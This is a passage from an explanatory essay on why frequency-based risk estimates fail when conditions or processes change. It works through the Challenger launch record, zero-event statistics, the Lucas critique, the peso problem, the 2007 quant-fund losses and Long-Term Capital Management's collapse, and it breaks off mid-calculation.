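# When risk estimates based on past frequencies fail because the underlying process changed

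## What an estimate from past frequencies assumes

Many risk estimates are rates of past events. An insurer divides the number of house fires by the number of houses, a hospital divides deaths in surgery by the number of operations, and each uses the result as the probability for the next house or operation. This method takes little work and is often accurate, but it assumes that whatever produced the past events will keep working in the same way, and people seldom state that assumption. Banks and funds estimated their losses like this before the hedge-fund collapse of 1998 and the mortgage crisis of 2007–2009, which later sections examine. An engineering record is an easier place to start because it is so short.

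NASA had launched the Space Shuttle 24 times without losing a vehicle or a crew before Challenger broke apart after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that, on management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

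The 24 good flights could not have settled that disagreement. A run of 24 flights without a loss has about a 79% chance of happening if the true risk is 1 in 100 per flight, and is practically certain if the risk is 1 in 100,000. Both camps should have expected such a run, so it was very weak evidence for choosing between them.

A *frequency* is the number of events divided by the number of trials, which in the shuttle's record was 0 out of 24. The *generating process* is the set of causes and conditions that produce those events. For the shuttle, it included the hardware, the weather at the pad, the way technicians assembled the boosters and the rules by which managers approved a launch. *Tail risk* is the probability and size of rare, very large losses. Counting past events is least reliable for estimating tail risk, because the rarer an event is, the more likely a record of any given length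 contains none.

*Stationarity* is the assumption that the statistical properties of a process stay the same over time, so that an early stretch of trials has the same probabilities as a later one of equal length. The shuttle's main engines did not meet this assumption, because they became more reliable as engineers found and fixed faults. By Feynman's account, they failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 failures in the first half and three in the second. An estimate that pooled all 16 would have overstated the failure rate in the second half by a factor of more than two.

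*Exchangeability* is a stricter condition than stationarity. It requires every ordering of the same outcomes to be equally probable. If three flights include one accident, the accident is equally likely to have happened on the first, second or third. Rainfall can be stationary without being exchangeable, because wet days come in runs even in a steady climate. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Someone tossing a coin of unknown bias learns about the next toss from each earlier one, so the tosses are dependent for that person, but their order does not matter. To estimate the risk of the next trial, an analyst has to treat it as exchangeable with those already recorded, an assumption that causes most of the problems with these estimates.

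### Two rules for a record of zero

The plain frequency is no help when nothing has happened. It comes to zero, and almost nobody believes that a thousand safe operations make the next one perfectly safe. Doctors meet this problem constantly. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, set out for surgeons a rule that he credited to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. Call the risk per trial p. The chance that one trial passes without an event is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all do so is (1 − p)^n. The higher the risk, the less likely the clean record. The rule looks for the value of p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

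(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. After n independent trials with no event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 trials.

That number is an upper limit in the sense that any higher risk would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Such records can still occur. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the probability of a clean run of 1,000 at a true risk of 0.5% as about 0.0067, or 1 in 150. Among many hospitals with spotless records, a few may well have a true risk above the limit. When records are short, the limit is very high. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died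 from an injured blood vessel, and the upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

A surgeon who wants a single probability for the next patient needs something else. Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied a formula in the 18th century, the *rule of succession*. Suppose that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without an event, each value keeps a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, the probability it gave to what happened. Scaled so that the weights add up to one, this becomes the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and the average of p under that density is

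1/(n + 2)

For n = 1,000 the answer is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, a third of the rule-of-three ceiling.

| Trials without an event | 95% upper bound, exact | Rule of three, 3/n | Rule of succession, 1/(n + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% | 0.0998% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.0100% | 0.0033% |

An estimate from Laplace's rule depends on its starting assumption as well as the data. With no trials at all, the rule gives a risk of one half, which is implausibly high for a rocket and even more so for a drug. Winkler, Smith and Fryback showed how much the starting assumption matters in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). In their example, 167 patients received a new X-ray contrast agent and none had a serious reaction, while the old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives a ceiling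 of 1.8%, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of about 0.6%. They then started from a more sensible belief, centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, the estimate was 0.022%, about 27 times lower than Laplace's. The gap comes entirely from the different starting beliefs. The lower estimate depends on the new agent being roughly like the old one, which the results from 167 patients do little to establish.

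It is also a mistake to use the ceiling as the estimate, even for the sake of caution. Winkler and colleagues faced this problem when Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three ceiling as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate, 1 in 14,000, gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure made the disorder look less likely. A milder form of this problem occurs in drug regulation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance under which companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects that turn up only after a drug is on sale, and warns that the result can overstate how common those effects are.

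Both rules assume that p stays fixed from trial to trial and that someone would have noticed any event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* addresses the second assumption, advising reviewers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. The estimate also depends on what counts as an event, as the shuttle record shows. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident listed ten damaged booster joints in 150 joint exposures. One was on the lost flight, and the other nine were spread over seven of the 24 flights that landed safely. Managers took the safe landings as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from the first pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and thought the managers had it backwards because the designers had never meant the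 rubber seals to erode at all.

Counting those 150 exposures separately also overstates the independent evidence. Each flight had six such joints, and all six spent the same night on the same launch pad. For causes shared by the joints on a flight, such as cold, the effective sample size was closer to 25 than to 150.

### If the process may have changed

Now drop the assumption that p stays fixed. Let q be the probability that the process has changed by the time of the next trial. The risk of that trial is then an average over the two possibilities:

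risk = (1 − q) × old rate + q × new rate

By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to put the upper bound on a failure rate as low as 0.01%. If the old rate was 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that the process has changed and now fails 5% of the time, the risk is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.51%. That is about fifty times the old rate, and 98% of it comes from the possible change. Even a one-in-500 chance of such a change would double the risk.

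The two inputs that dominate this sum, q and the new rate, cannot be estimated from the record. If the change comes after the last recorded trial, every value of q and every new rate fit the old data equally well. Going from 30,000 clean trials to 300,000 would not help, because it only shrinks the first term, which was already negligible. An analyst might estimate q from how often similar processes have changed before, but that means consulting a different record and deciding what counts as similar.

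The 0.51% also applies to one trial only. Treating a hundred trials as independent, each with that risk, gives a 40% chance of at least one accident. The correct figure is about 11%, provided the change either has already happened or will not happen during the run. If the process has changed, an accident within a hundred trials is nearly certain. If it has not, the chance is about 1%. The average describes neither case very well, so it is better to find out first, where possible, whether the process has changed.

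In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied the same formula to a related problem, the chance that a scientific argument for safety contains a mistake. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens given a flaw, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They accept that accurate values for the two unknown inputs will hardly ever be available, and claim only that crude ones are enough to change how we should interpret a very small estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. An estimate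 that small adds almost nothing to the overall probability, which then depends on the chance that the physics behind the estimate is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is.

Ord and colleagues note that extra uncertainty doesn't necessarily raise the estimate of an arbitrary risk. When the initial estimate is extremely low, however, nearly any alternative is higher, so the average rises. The same reasoning applies when the underlying process may have changed. The possibility of a change usually raises an estimate of one in ten thousand, but it could raise or lower an estimate of one in ten, because engineers often change a process to make it safer, as they did with the shuttle's main engines. The formula also doesn't justify choosing an alarmingly high new rate. A 10% chance of a change that raises the risk from 0.01% to 0.1% gives a total of 0.019%, less than double the old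 rate. With the same 10% chance, a fiftyfold increase would require a new rate of about 5%, and anyone claiming such an increase would have to justify that rate.

David Hume argued in the 18th century that past experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, because any such proof already assumes the resemblance. His argument applies equally to sunrises and rocket launches, so it cannot help anyone decide which records to trust; that requires knowledge of causes. After applying his own rule to the sunrise, Laplace remarked that a person who understands what regulates the days and seasons should be far more confident than the count alone would justify.

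### Which past cases count

A frequency also depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to the present one to supply its probability. For the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, a safety officer counted every earlier flight of a solid-fuel rocket and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature designs, leaving out the early flights on which engineers discover their mistakes. He allowed that special care with parts and inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no people. Their objection had some merit, since crewed flights did get more care. But there had been only 24 shuttle flights, and by the rule of three it would take 300,000 flights without a failure to support management's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

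Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as a defect of the theory that defines probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects rival theories, including those that treat probability as a physical tendency or as a degree of belief, at least in any version informative enough to guide action. He separated a metaphysical problem from a practical one. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of an event is, given that the event belongs to many classes at once. Hájek's answer is that there is no single number, because probability is always relative to a condition. The chance of loss given a shuttle launch and the chance of loss given a launch in freezing weather can therefore differ without contradiction. He conceded that the practical problem remains, because someone deciding whether to launch still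 has to know which of these numbers to act on.

Later work has mostly not solved that second problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that interpreting probabilities as degrees of belief does not remove it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* says that statistical tools can keep the problem small for systems that make a great many predictions at once, but does not claim that these tools can solve it for a single case, such as a launch decision.

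It makes sense to use the narrowest class that still has enough members to count, but every relevant detail an analyst adds makes the class smaller as well as a better match. On the morning of the Challenger launch, the air temperature was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, so the class of shuttle launches in such cold was empty. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. That was the calculated joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight in the Presidential Commission's list of damaged joints, and two joints had eroded on that flight. In effect, the engineers were refusing to apply the record to conditions colder than those it covered. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know of the engineers' advice.

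## How a changed process differs from other reasons a record misleads

The shuttle's 24 safe flights were a poor guide to the Challenger launch because there were too few of them and because none had taken off in such cold. With another hundred launches in mild weather, NASA would have had a larger sample but learned nothing about launching in the cold. People usually respond to a bad estimate by collecting more of the same data, which helps if the sample was too small but not if the conditions have changed.

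Most failures of risk estimates based on past frequencies have one of five causes: too few observations, a distribution with heavier tails than the analyst assumed, a state the process could always have entered but had not yet, outcomes missing from the record, or a change in the process. Only a change in the process can make a previously correct rate wrong, since in the other four cases the rate was wrong or very uncertain from the start.

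### Misjudging a process that has not changed

The shuttle's 24 flights were too few to distinguish a failure risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 100,000. After 300 flights without a failure, NASA could have begun to tell them apart, because a run that long would have only a 5% chance of happening if the true risk were 1 in 100. More trials are enough to fix this problem, provided they come from the same process.

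A long record can still produce a bad estimate if the analyst fits the wrong curve to it. The usual choice is the normal distribution, or bell curve, whose scale is the standard deviation (*sigma*), a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. Under a normal curve, the probability of a deviation falls extremely fast as its size grows. Adult heights roughly follow such a curve, but flood damage and stock-market losses have *heavy tails*, meaning that very large values are far more common than a normal curve with the same standard deviation implies. An insurer who fits a normal curve to flood claims may match the ordinary years well but badly underestimate the worst one. Switching to a heavy-tailed distribution will do more to correct this error than adding another year of claims, and the claims already on file may be enough to choose one.

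An *unsampled state* is a condition that an unchanged process can always enter but rarely or never did during the period of record. For example, if a hospital's mains electricity has never failed, its record of safe operations covers only hours when the mains were working, so it gives no information about the backup generator. The hospital was always exposed to a power cut, so the process has not changed when one happens. Its managers would learn nothing about the generator from another decade of uninterrupted power, but they could look at hospitals that have had power cuts, or switch off the mains one night to see whether the generator starts.

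Missing outcomes are harder to notice. Suppose 1,000 investment funds each have a 10% chance of collapsing in any year. After ten years about 349 are left. An investor who looks only at those finds 3,490 fund-years without a collapse and, using the rule of three, puts the yearly risk below 0.09%. This is *survivorship bias*, and studying more survivors only makes the wrong answer look more precise. To correct it, the investor has to find out what happened to every fund that existed in the first year.

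A huge sample does not protect against missing cases either. The economist John Kay gives the example of the magazine *Literary Digest*, which in 1936 sent out about ten million questionnaires and predicted from 2.3 million replies that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt in a landslide. Roosevelt won all but two states. The magazine took names from sources such as its subscription list and records of telephone and car owners, which left out many poorer voters. People who were angry with Roosevelt were also more likely to reply. A random sample of 2.3 million would have had a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point. *Observer selection* is the extreme form of this problem. Nobody is left to record a disaster that kills every observer, so the absence of such disasters from human history is weak evidence that they are rare. For asteroid impacts, craters on the Moon are better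 evidence, because an impact there does not kill observers on Earth.

A record that is long, complete and correctly analysed can still mislead if the process behind it has changed. Suppose a bridge has carried cars safely for 50 years and the council then opens it to 40-tonne lorries. The old record no longer gives the risk of collapse, however many cars it includes. An engineer who knows what load the bridge can bear can estimate the new risk before the first lorry crosses.

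The econometricians Hendry and Mizon make a similar distinction. They separate *instance unpredictability*, in which an extreme outcome comes from a known distribution, from *extrinsic unpredictability*, in which the distribution itself shifts without warning. The Oxford Martin School, a research institute, illustrates the difference with dice. Ten sixes in a row come up about once in 60 million tries, so somebody would probably roll them if a billion people played every day. But if a cheat has hidden a magnet that favours sixes, that calculation no longer applies. Unlike the dice player, who starts out knowing the distribution, someone working from a record has to infer it, so small samples, wrong curves and missing cases need separate places in the list.

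### A portfolio with two states

Heavy tails and unsampled states can come from the same process. For example, a portfolio's daily results might follow a normal curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation that is 1 on 95% of days and 5 on the rest. An analyst whose record contains only calm days estimates a standard deviation of 1 and would describe a loss of 10 as a 10-sigma event. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that a normal curve produces a 10-sigma loss about once in 5.2 × 10²⁰ years, nearly 40 billion times the age of the universe.

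In the turbulent state, however, a loss of 10 is only two standard deviations, and a normal curve gives a loss of at least that size a probability of 2.275% a day. The overall probability is

0.05 × 0.02275 ≈ 0.00114

or about once in 880 trading days. At 250 trading days a year, that is every three and a half years. Nothing about the portfolio has changed when the loss arrives.

Another analyst might have a record that includes the turbulent days in their proper proportion. The standard deviation of all the days together is √(0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 25), or about 1.48. If this analyst fits a single normal curve with that value, a loss of 10 is a 6.7-sigma event, expected about once in 500 million years. This analyst has the turbulent days that the first one lacked but fitted the wrong curve, so a curve with heavier tails would fix the estimate without new data.

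An analyst is more likely to miss the turbulent state if its days come in clusters. If each day had its own independent 5% chance of being turbulent, the probability of a whole year without a turbulent day would be about 3 in a million. Suppose instead that turbulent spells last 100 days on average and calm spells 1,900. The share of turbulent days is still 5%, but a four-year record now has about a 56% chance of containing none. Large losses also cluster, since a 100-day turbulent spell should bring two or three losses above 10, and there may then be none for years. Andrew Haldane looked for this effect in real economic series by comparing calm and long-run data, as a later section describes.

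Now suppose that the fund's managers borrow enough to make every position five times larger, so that the standard deviation rises from 1 to 5 and stays there. That is a process change, and losses of at least 10 will occur about once every 44 days until the managers reduce the borrowing. On the day of the first such loss, an analyst can't tell from the results alone whether the process has changed or the fund is in a temporary turbulent spell. The loss has the same 2.275% probability in both cases, so an analyst who thought them equally likely beforehand should still think so afterwards. The analyst could find out which it is by checking how much the fund has borrowed.

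### Changed conditions, changed relations and changed behaviour

The borrowing in that example is only one way for a process to change. If drivers have one accident per 10,000 trips on dry roads and four per 10,000 on wet roads, and 10% of trips take place in the rain, the overall rate is 1.3 per 10,000. If the climate becomes wetter and that share rises to 40%, the overall rate rises to 2.2, even though the relation between rain and accidents has stayed the same. Because only the inputs have changed, an analyst can correct the estimate by giving the wet trips in the old record more weight. This works only when the record includes enough cases from the new conditions. NASA, for example, had no earlier launches near 36°F to reweight.

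The relation between driving conditions and accident risk can also change. If new tyres halve the accident rate on wet roads, reweighting the records of trips on old tyres will not reveal the drop. The analyst needs data from trips on the new tyres, or tests of how well they grip. Finally, people can change the relation by acting on the estimate. Drivers who hear that a road has a good safety record may drive faster on it, so the estimate may become less reliable as it becomes better known.

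In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, applied this kind of reasoning to the models that governments used to choose policies. Those models had the form

next state of the economy = F(current state, policy, θ, random shock)

where θ (theta) stands for a set of numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, economists put each one into the equation and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. A new policy changes their expectations, so it also changes θ. He was explicit that he was not complaining about errors in estimating the old structure of the economy. Someone who knew it perfectly would still get the wrong answer, because a different structure would be in place after the policy changed.

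His best-known example concerns the *Phillips curve*, the observed tendency of unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. Lucas's version relates inflation to output. In simplified form:

output above its trend = a × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose a is 0.5 and people have long expected 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output by 1%, because sellers mistake part of the general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods. An economist studying the years when people expected 2% will find a stable trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears. More data from the earlier years would only have made the estimate of the old trade-off more precise.

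Lucas also showed that the error could be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax credits affected business investment by assuming that firms regarded each change as permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy machinery now instead of later. Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, after an average of five years without one, could raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He thought a more realistic allowance for delays would probably lower that figure somewhat.

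Forecasts from past data can still be useful under the Lucas critique. Lucas accepted that the big economic models forecast well over short periods, partly because people usually adapt slowly and forecasters keep adjusting their equations. He also noted that some changes in θ have other causes, such as new technology. He proposed estimating how behaviour depends on the policy rule, which he thought possible when people know and understand the rule. He saw no way to predict the response to a series of unannounced, improvised decisions. Mortgage lending before 2008, covered in a later section, tests the critique in a case where the people responding were lenders and borrowers.

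Charles Goodhart had come to a similar conclusion by watching central banks, as he recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s they began setting targets for the money supply, and each country tended to choose the measure of money that had the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and high inflation might have explained some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a steady pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

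Selection could account for part of what Goodhart saw. If officials pick the steadiest of several relations, some of its steadiness was probably luck, and it will tend to become less steady even if nobody changes their behaviour. But selection alone should leave it about as unsteady as the others. Goodhart's impression that it became less steady than the others is therefore some evidence that the targets themselves had an effect. It is not strong evidence, and he described his law as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, without the deeper analysis behind Lucas's argument.

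He still considered it the more general of the two ideas because it includes the behaviour of the authorities, who may change what they do to show that they have met a target. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the law concerns genuine regularities, which depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, rather than coincidental patterns. People have since applied the name so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous, according to Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The original version is the useful one for risk estimates, because a low measured risk can lead people to lend more, borrow more or take less care, which then raises the risk.

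### The peso problem

An unsampled state is not always easy to distinguish from a changed process. A standard example in economics is the Mexican peso, which Mexico held at a fixed dollar rate from 1954 until it devalued in August 1976. For some time before the devaluation, traders in peso futures had priced in a fall while the rate stayed fixed. Anyone comparing their forecasts with the actual exchange rate would have found the same error month after month and might have concluded that the traders were irrational.

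Suppose traders saw a 2% chance each month that the peso would lose 40% of its value. They would price it 0.8% below the official rate, and in every month without a devaluation they would appear to be wrong by 0.8%. Even if their 2% estimate was right, there was a 30% chance of five years passing without a devaluation. Lewis (1991) credits the economist Kenneth Rogoff with first pointing out this effect, and examines whether expectations of a switch in monetary policy had similarly affected American interest rates between 1979 and 1982.

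Economists have defined the *peso problem* in ways that suggest different kinds of failure. *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies* (Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall, 2001) describes a sample in which states occur much more or less often than their true probabilities imply, which is an unsampled state. Evans's *Peso Problems* refers to possible sudden shifts in the distribution of future shocks, which sounds more like a changed process. Yet Bekaert and colleagues credit their definition to Evans, so the two wordings are hardly rival theories. The difference comes from how much one includes in the process. Devaluation was always a possible state if the process includes the Mexican government and its reasons for defending the peso, but it ended the process if that includes only a currency trading at a fixed rate.

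The wider definition is useful in practice because other countries may have been through the state that is missing from one country's record. Bekaert and colleagues used other countries' records to study the *expectations hypothesis*, which holds that a long-term interest rate is the average of the short-term rates investors expect, plus a constant. American data seemed to contradict it. In the early 1980s the five-year rate reached 15.9%, and Bekaert and colleagues estimated that investors who believed the hypothesis could reasonably have considered short-term rates of about 23% possible. American short-term rates never went above 16.3% in the sample, but rates near 23% did occur in other developed countries, and Italy, Japan and Australia all had rates above 19%.

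The paper pooled data from seven countries and estimated a model in which interest rates move among three "regimes". This is an unchanged process with several states, like the two-state portfolio, despite the name, because the rules for moving between states stay fixed. Pooling considerably weakened the evidence against the expectations hypothesis, but the tests still rejected it. When the premium on long-term bonds was allowed to vary a little over time, the tests rejected the hypothesis for five-year bonds but not for one-year or three-year bonds.

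Pooling also requires assuming that all seven countries' interest rates come from the same distribution, an assumption the authors admit seems strong. This is the reference class problem again, and a reader who thinks American monetary policy is unlike Italy's will give the pooled result less weight. Without outside evidence, though, the peso explanation is too easy to invoke, since an imagined disaster could account for almost any persistent error or unexplained profit. Economists may also disagree about what makes the missing event bad. *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2011) attributes the profits from borrowing in a low-interest currency and lending in a high-interest one to a peso problem. But it concludes that investors feared a time when money would be especially valuable to them, and that the losses on the trade itself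 need not be enormous.

### "25-standard deviation moves"

In August 2007, funds that traded shares by computer model suddenly lost heavily. Khandani and Lo cite month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable ones. Goldman Sachs's flagship fund of this type was down 27% since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

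Dowd and colleagues showed that, on a normal curve, a 25-sigma daily loss would be expected about once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, far less often than the once in 100,000 years that some commentators reported. The table compares their figures with those for the two-state portfolio and for a common heavy-tailed curve, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

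| Daily loss, in standard deviations of the calm record | Normal curve (Dowd and colleagues) | Two-state portfolio | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13,932 years | 0.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10²⁰ years | 3.5 years | 19 years |
| 15 | 1.1 × 10⁴⁸ years | 59 years | 64 years |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10⁸⁶ years | 2,500 years | 150 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 280,000 years | 295 years |

A loss that a model makes this improbable is overwhelming evidence against the model. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this argument about a claimed "10 sigma" event at Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. It calls the idea Wittgenstein's ruler, because someone who measures a table with an unreliable ruler may be learning about the ruler. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two models after an event are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of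 the probabilities they gave it. Suppose an analyst starts at a million to one in favour of the normal curve over the two-state model, then sees a loss of 10. That loss had a probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ under the normal curve and 0.00114 under the two-state model, so the odds are now about 150 trillion to one against the normal curve.

Kay similarly argues that a probability calculated from a model has to be combined with the probability that the model is true. Ord and colleagues, who reasoned the same way about safety arguments, accepted rough estimates of the chance of a mistake, but Kay doubts that anyone can attach meaning to such a number. The disagreement hardly matters for rejecting the normal curve, because any starting probability for the two-state model above about 1 in 10²⁰ is enough to do so. It matters much more for choosing a replacement. A loss of 10 has a daily probability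 of about 1 in 4,800 under the heavy-tailed curve, 1 in 880 under the two-state model and 1 in 44 if the standard deviation has permanently risen to 5. The highest of these probabilities is only about 100 times the lowest, so an analyst's earlier beliefs about the causes can easily outweigh the difference.

Too few observations can't alone explain the 25-sigma days. With a year of daily results from a normal process, the typical error in the estimated standard deviation is about 4%, but the estimate would have to be too small by a factor of eight to turn a 3-sigma loss into a 25-sigma one. Picking out the unluckiest fund doesn't explain them either, since under a normal distribution a loss that large would be extremely improbable even among a million funds. Selection could have contributed earlier, if firms tried many strategies and kept those with the calmest past results. Salmon (2007),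 in *One Question for David Viniar*, observed at the time that markets were volatile but not that volatile, which suggests that the standard deviation in Goldman's model was much too small.

Dowd and colleagues dismiss heavy tails as an excuse. They argue that moving the decimal point a hundred places makes no practical difference to a probability as small as the one they calculated. That is true of their example, a probability of the order of 10⁻³⁶, but some tails are much heavier. Under the Student's t curve in the table, a 25-sigma loss comes about once in 295 years, which is unusual but believable. But the curve can't easily explain such losses "several days in a row". If the days are independent, two in succession should happen about once in 22 million years.

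*Critical Market Crashes* raises the same issue about the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by 3.8%, 2.4%, 4.6% and 22.6% on four consecutive trading days. Daily price changes are close to independent most of the time, but this run suggests that they had temporarily become linked. Either a persistent state or a changed process would produce such runs. The two-state portfolio is too mild to account for August 2007, since it produces a loss of 25 only once in 280,000 years. With a standard deviation of 12.5 on turbulent days, the wait for such a loss would again be 880 days.

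Telling a persistent state from a changed process requires evidence about causes. In a later version of their study, Khandani and Lo simulated the returns of share-trading strategies and found that the trouble had begun in July and lasted until the end of the year, which is also evidence against explaining it as a few isolated bad draws. Clifford Asness, co-founder of the investment firm AQR, suggested a cause in an interview for *Markets Quake, and a 'Neutral' Strategy Slips* (Nocera, 2007). He said that when a firm like his succeeds, it attracts imitators and its risk increases. When one fund has to sell, it can push down the prices of shares that other funds also hold. If that happened in 2007, the good record had helped change the process by attracting imitators, and ten more years of returns from before they arrived would not have shown the danger.

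## How Long-Term Capital Management's risk estimates failed in 1998

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) that imitation nearly bankrupted Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998. Clifford Asness's explanation for August 2007, that success attracts imitators, is very similar. LTCM was a hedge fund, a private and lightly regulated investment pool, based in Greenwich, Connecticut. Its founder, John Meriwether, had led a very profitable trading group at the bank Salomon Brothers, and its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1997. They measured risk much as the leading banks did and added safety margins, so carelessness with the data can't fully explain the fund's near-bankruptcy.

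### A small gap and a large loss

Most of LTCM's trades were *convergence trades*. The fund bought the cheaper of two similar assets and sold the more expensive one short, which means borrowing an asset, selling it and buying it back later. If the two prices converged, LTCM made money whichever way the market moved. For example, shares in Royal Dutch and Shell were claims on fixed portions of one group's income, but in 1997 Royal Dutch traded about 8% above the price that this split implied. LTCM bet that the premium would shrink. The premium rose above 17% during the crisis and did not disappear until the spring of 2001, more than two years after LTCM's partners had lost control of the fund.

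Such gaps are usually too small to earn much without borrowed money. MacKenzie describes a $5 billion trade on the *swap spread*, the difference between the fixed interest rate in a swap contract and the yield on a government bond of similar length. LTCM put up $100–125 million of its own capital. The trade earned $35 million within eight months, which is 0.7% of the position but 28–35% of the capital.

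Losses grow in the same proportion. Imagine a trade of that size, backed by $125 million, that profits if the spread narrows. Suppose also that the bonds lose about 7% of their value for each percentage point by which the spread widens. If it widens by 0.23 points, the loss is

$5 billion × 7 × 0.0023 ≈ $80 million

That is 1.6% of the position and 64% of the capital. The average American swap spread widened by this much between June–July and September 1998. The trade might still pay off in full at maturity, but the fund has to survive until then, and its trading partners demand more *collateral* (cash or safe bonds held as security) each time prices move against it.

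### What the fund expected and what it lost

LTCM began 1998 with $4.8 billion in capital, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the U.S. President's Working Group on Financial Markets. It held more than $125 billion in assets at the end of August. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, put its *leverage*, the ratio of assets to capital, at 28 to 1. Four large securities firms had ratios between 22 and 34, so LTCM's ratio alone wasn't extraordinary. But the Working Group thought LTCM's exposure to some market risks was probably several times that of a major dealer's usual trading portfolio.

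The fund's risk model gave an annual standard deviation of 14.5% of capital. With $4.8 billion in capital, that is about $700 million a year, or $44 million a day. *ltcm speaks* (2007), a blog post that appears to reproduce an older article, reports that managers said they kept the daily figure at about $45 million.

On August 21, four days after Russia defaulted on its rouble debt, LTCM lost $550 million, about 12 of those daily standard deviations. Over the whole month it lost $1.8 billion. The Working Group's figures show its capital falling from $4.1 billion to $2.3 billion, which matches the 44% loss that MacKenzie reports. That was a 10.5-sigma loss under the fund's own model, and a 7.6-sigma loss under the higher annual volatility of 20% that investors had been told to expect. In September LTCM lost most of its remaining capital. On September 23, fourteen banks agreed to put in about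 $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund, which left the original owners with about $400 million.

LTCM's worst month from March 1994 to December 1997 was a loss of only 2.9%, according to Stulz's *Risk Management Failures* (2008). But by the rule of three, 46 months without a much larger loss could not rule out a 6.5% monthly chance of one, or about one every 15 months. Any confidence that such losses were rarer than that had to come from market data and the fund's understanding of its trades.

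### A short history and concentrated bets

The economist Philippe Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, argues that LTCM severely underestimated its risk because it relied on recent history and concentrated its bets. He also points out that anyone who uses the same *covariance matrix* to choose positions and to measure their risk will get a biased measurement. This matrix is a table of how much each asset's price varies and how closely each pair of prices moves together.

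To see why, take two bonds that each have a standard deviation of 10% a year. A fund that buys one and sells the other short has a standard deviation of

10% × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

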